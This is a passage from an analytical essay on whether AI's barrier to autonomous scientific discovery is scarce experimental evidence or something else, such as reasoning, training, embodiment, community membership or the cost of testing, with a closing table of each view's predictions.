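Duraisamy has a better argument that does not depend on any of this. A model trained on static data, however large, learns which things occur together, but a scientist needs to know what happens when somebody intervenes. Duraisamy says this knowledge has to come from interaction with the world or with a reliable causal model of it. Michael Faraday, for example, discovered electromagnetic induction by experiment, decades before James Clerk Maxwell wrote down the equations that describe it.

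This is a good argument for experiments, but it doesn't show that AI faces a barrier beyond the lack of them. Written records are also more useful than the argument implies. A paper in which a chemist adds copper and reports the yield describes an intervention, and a model can learn from it without running the experiment. Duraisamy's remark that AI mostly works at the level of association is also less accurate now than in 2025, because models can now work out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them.

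Duraisamy has another argument, which might hold even if experiments were free. A failed synthesis could mean that an instrument was out of adjustment, that the model was wrong or that the compound can't exist. He concludes that the system will always need human judgment because of this ambiguity. But a chemist would recalibrate the instrument, test it on a known compound and try again, and Duraisamy gives no reason why a machine could never learn to do the same. If experiments were free, the machine could repeat these steps as often as needed.

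### Twelve models with similar ideas

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* attributes the problem to how companies train AI. The researchers, most of them at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, argue that training models to give answers people prefer pushes the models towards consensus, so they propose a narrow range of hypotheses.

To look for this effect, the researchers tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI on 50 papers about materials and 52 about biology. In one task, a model saw a summary of a paper's experiments and had to recover the hypothesis behind them. This task has a right answer, so the researchers wanted similar outputs. In the other task, a model read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses that would extend the work. Each model did each task ten times per paper. The researchers turned each answer into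 a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

On the open-ended task, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.72 for the materials papers, and answers from different companies' models had 0.64. For biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. The researchers also estimated the effective number of distinct ideas in ten answers, which ranges from 1 if all are identical to 10 if they have nothing in common. Ten materials hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

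Consulting many models appears to add little variety. But hypotheses that extend the same paper are bound to share a subject and vocabulary, and these figures compare the models only with one another, so they don't show whether ten scientists would vary more. The experiment also can't show that preference training caused the similarity, because it didn't compare each model before and after that training. The researchers say only that the results are consistent with that explanation.

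*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) provides a partial check. 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely, so more reasoning seems to relieve part of the problem. However, no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that some effect doesn't exist), which people did more freely. The ratings are an imperfect guide to good science, because the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own.

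The Delhi paper makes a stronger case about information the models lack. Journals mostly publish successes, and experienced researchers rarely write down which recipes are unreliable or which measurements look too clean. Suppose a recipe works one time in 20, and 100 laratories try it once each. About five succeed and publish. A model trained on the journals would get five successes and no failures. With perfect reasoning, it might infer that some failures went unreported, but not how many. If it tried the recipe five times itself, there would be a 77% chance that every attempt failed, and it would soon learn that the reports were unreliable.

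In 2016, chemists trained a program on their own unpublished failed experiments, and it chose conditions for making new vanadium selenites more successfully than experienced chemists did. The program could learn the missing knowledge once the chemists supplied the records.

A model may ignore records even when it has them. The paper cites an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs, and in only 26% did they revise a belief because a result had refuted it. This difficulty could remain even if experiments were free, since an agent that disregards results wouldn't benefit from more of them. But it would be a failure of reasoning, and perhaps a temporary one, because later models have found the rules of games they had never seen by testing and correcting their ideas.

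The Delhi researchers say that all of these challenges grow as feedback on a system's errors becomes harder to get and less complete. They don't dispute that AI can be autonomous in mathematics, but checking a new battery material takes hours by approximate calculation and can take months by synthesis. They also recommend using simulators as verifiers for training, and cite work in which training on simulated data improved a model's results on physics Olympiad problems. This suggests they think simulated experience can be useful for science.

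### The leap to a new idea

Tom Zahavy, in The Decoder's account of his argument, comes closest to identifying a barrier that would remain even if experiments were free. He distinguishes deduction, which applies rules, and induction, which finds patterns, from abduction, which invents a cause for something surprising. He grants that language models can already choose the best explanation from a list of known ones, and could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks they couldn't have arrived at those assumptions themselves, because nobody had yet put anything like them into words.

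Einstein arrived at general relativity by imagining an observer in free fall who feels no weight. Zahavy concludes that this leap requires a simulated body. Demis Hassabis takes a similar view in an interview described in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026). He doubts that today's models could rediscover relativity from the evidence Einstein had, and suggests that AI needs to understand "the world of atoms" as well as logic. He expects models that generate video to be useful for science because he considers imagination a type of simulation.

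If Zahavy is right, AI lacks the ability to invent hypotheses. A perfect reasoner would have that ability by definition, so it belongs in the first row of the table. Einstein's example also doesn't require much contact with the world. Anyone who had jumped off a wall knew the feeling of weightlessness, and writers had described it. Einstein's achievement was to see what followed from it. Having a body may be a good way to acquire such intuitions, but the example doesn't show that it is the only way.

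The sociologist Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, thinks the barrier is that the machine is cut off from other scientists. In his view, frontier science needs a community that engages with the world and invents new language for what it finds there. His example is BACON, an early AI program that people credited in the 1980s with rediscovering Kepler's laws. BACON found a pattern in numbers that already fitted those laws, but it didn't collect the observations or decide which of them were noise. Collins accepts that computers can discover things in what he calls a closed space, including things no human could find.

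Cheap experiments would remove part of this difficulty, because repeated measurements can separate a signal from random noise and a second kind of instrument can expose a bias in the first. But they wouldn't make a machine part of a scientific community, and Collins may be right that a claim becomes accepted science only when other scientists take it up. If so, the machine lacks colleagues rather than a world model, and people could change that by choosing to work with it.

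### Instruments and inherited records

One argument against a separate barrier is that human physicists have never been inside an atom either. In 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin metal foil and found that a few bounced back. Ernest Rutherford concluded from this that atoms have a small, dense nucleus. The experimenters inhabited the atomic world in the only sense that matters here, because they could act on atoms and observe the real results. A computer connected to the same apparatus could do the same.

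The early universe is an even better example. Nobody can act on it, yet cosmologists have learned a great deal from the light it left behind. So some discoveries about a target world don't require inhabiting it, as long as some evidence from that world is available.

The best reply is that physicists bring a lifetime of experience to their instruments. Rutherford knew what it was like for a ball to bounce off something solid. Interpreting a measurement also takes expertise. In battery research, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, it takes expertise to separate the resistance of the material itself from that of the boundaries between its grains and of the electrical contacts. Scientists don't write down much of what they know about this, so a machine that has only read about laboratories is at a real disadvantage. But human students also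 start without this expertise and acquire it by using the instruments.

Language models are also trained on the records of centuries of experiments, so they don't start from nothing as AlphaZero did. A model may be able to make discoveries without any new experiment, by combining results from fields whose specialists don't talk to each other.

However, the records leave out most failures, and they reflect the questions that people in the past thought worth asking. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a five-fold symmetry that the accepted theory ruled out for crystals. Colleagues were hostile for years, though he eventually won a Nobel Prize. A model trained on the crystallography of 1981 could reasonably have classified his pattern as an error. But most human experts made the same mistake from the same records, and more evidence finally changed their minds. The example shows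 that relying on old data is a danger for people as well as machines.

### A theorem about competent agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must already contain a model of its environment, which might make the debate unnecessary.

Their environment is a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and has at least two actions. The transition rule never changes, and P is the probability that a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n things to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible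 agent. Then anyone who can see which actions it chooses for which goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that sometimes opens a hatch. Before pulling it 100 times, the robot presses one of two buttons. If it presses green, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most k times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than k times. A perfect agent always presses the button that gives it the better chance of success. If it presses red for every k up to 29 and green from 30 onwards, the hatch must open on about 30% of pulls. We can therefore work out this rate from the robot's choices, even though its software may not contain an explicit number for it.

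For example, let P be 0.5, n be 101 and δ be 0.5, so that the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one. The error is then at most √(0.5/50), or 0.1. Making the goals 100 times as long reduces this maximum to 0.01. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001 and the other numbers stay the same, the error can be about 0.006, roughly six times P. An agent could therefore meet the conditions without learning about a danger as rare as the warehouse robot's cable.

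Richens and colleagues also show that an agent concerned only with the next state needn't contain a model. They tested their method for recovering transition probabilities on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

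*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. This limit makes sense because a robot that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The proof also needs fewer kinds of goals. For agents that don't act at random, choices between two sequences are enough.

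Another of his extensions covers agents that can't fully see the state of the world. The goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. He concedes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an ideal agent might not need to know the world at all. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, all agents do equally well. Scientists' goals are partly about observations, because they check their predictions against instrument readings and not against the underlying state.

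The theorem counts against the version of the modelling claim in which engineers have to add a world model separately, because an agent that learns to achieve enough goals will acquire one in the process. But the model describes only the environment in which the agent is competent. AlphaZero's success at chess doesn't imply that it has a model of gravity. If an agent steers perfectly through a simulator that uses a law with the wrong exponent, the theorem guarantees that the agent contains an accurate model of that incorrect law.

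Someone who believes in the barrier can therefore use the same theorem to argue for it. If competence in the real world requires an accurate model of it, then becoming competent is at least as hard as learning how the world works. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion, and add that some learning in the environment will be necessary, at whatever speed the environment allows. An AI would still need evidence to gain both the model and the competence.

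### Discovery as evaluation

Richard Sutton suggested a different name for the difficulty in a talk in June 2026. He describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a system produces different options, tests them and keeps what works. He thinks evolution, science and reinforcement learning all work this way. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar account of creative thought in 1960.

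Richard Sutton argues that generative AI can produce variations but can't tell which are good. Results copied from its training data may be good but aren't new, and random departures from that data are seldom good. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* explains that he means "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't test its own output as it runs. He counts AlphaGo, AlphaFold, AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code among the systems capable of true discovery.

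Sutton's own list includes Claude Code, which runs on a language model, so the list undermines any general conclusion about such models. The Context's unsigned commentary *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) makes this criticism and argues that he confuses a model with a system. A language model alone may have no way to test its output, but connecting it to a compiler or proof checker provides one. The criticism is fair, but it does not affect Sutton's account of discovery. The commentary agrees that machines succeeded first in mathematics and programming because testing there costs almost nothing, while in most of the natural sciences it is expensive or ambiguous.

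If Sutton is right, discoveries about nature are hard for AI because testing ideas against nature is slow and expensive. Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which other laboratories had independently made 736 by the time of publication. That is about one in 3,000, but nobody had tried to make most of the rest, so the figure mainly shows how far predictions can outnumber tests.

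A defender of the modelling claim can reply that scientists can't test every candidate, so they need a model to choose among them. Chemists often put the number of possible small, drug-like molecules at around 10⁶⁰. A laboratory that tested a billion every second would need some 10⁴³ years to test them all. Something has to predict which ones are worth making, and better predictions mean fewer tests. This is the best argument for world models, and it rests on their use in reducing the number of experiments. How accurate the model has to be therefore depends on how many experiments the scientist can run.

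*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) applies this idea to AI scientists. The system generates ideas with deliberately little guidance about the task, then uses a learned judge to discard some before testing. The judge learns from earlier proposals on the same task and their measured results. It only has to avoid discarding good ideas, which is easier than identifying the best one. A judge that can't distinguish the best of 100 proposals from the second best may still place both in the top half. In the researchers' comparison, the learned judge kept more of the top proposals than language models that judged from a prompt. Evans similarly found that automated judges agreed only weakly with scientists, but that training one on human ratings improved agreement. In both studies, judgment improved with data from outside the model, although scientists' opinions are a poorer guide to nature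 than test results.

### What each position predicts

These positions can sound alike because nearly everyone agrees that AI should reason well and run experiments. The people who hold them differ more clearly in what they expect to happen next.

| Main obstacle | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (Yudkowsky, King) | Better models find new laws in old data, and measurements later confirm them | Better models get stuck on the same data until new measurements arrive |
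| Cost of testing (Sutton) | Fields with fast, cheap tests advance first, and extra tests help even an unchanged model | Tests become cheap in some field, but discoveries don't speed up |
| Design of the systems (Duraisamy) | Larger models of the present kind level off, and human judgment stays necessary | One of them completes a long investigation alone and finds a new mechanism |
| Training (*Agentic AI Scientists*) | Records of failure and more varied training help more than size does | Bigger models trained in the old way propose varied ideas and drop refuted ones |
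| A feel for the physical world (Zahavy, Hassabis) | Models with visual or simulated experience rediscover relativity, and text-only models fail | A text-only model succeeds without having seen the answer |
| Membership of a community (Collins) | AI finds patterns only in data that people have already agreed on | A machine shows that something specialists dismissed as noise is real, and they accept it |

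Hassabis's test could distinguish between two of these positions if researchers ran it on a pair of models. Both would learn from the same writings up to 1911, and one would also train on video or in a simulated world. The simulation would have to leave out relativity so that the model couldn't learn it there. If only the model with the extra training succeeded, Zahavy's case would look much stronger. If both failed, it would be hard to tell whether the writings or the models were inadequate.

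Researchers could test whether better reasoning can make up for less evidence by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same laboratory, once with 100 experiments and once with 10,000. If the stronger model did as well with 100 as the weaker one did with 10,000, reasoning would be a good substitute for data on that problem. If both did badly with 100 and well with 10,000, the main problem would be a lack of evidence. If both did badly with either number, but human scientists could solve the problem with the same 10,000 experiments, the results would match what Duraisamy expects.

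The best places to look for a barrier other than a lack of evidence are fields where robots already test thousands of mixtures, such as making proteins without cells. Anyone who thinks such a barrier exists should expect AI to keep improving recipes in these fields without ever explaining why they work, even as experiments get cheaper and models reason better.
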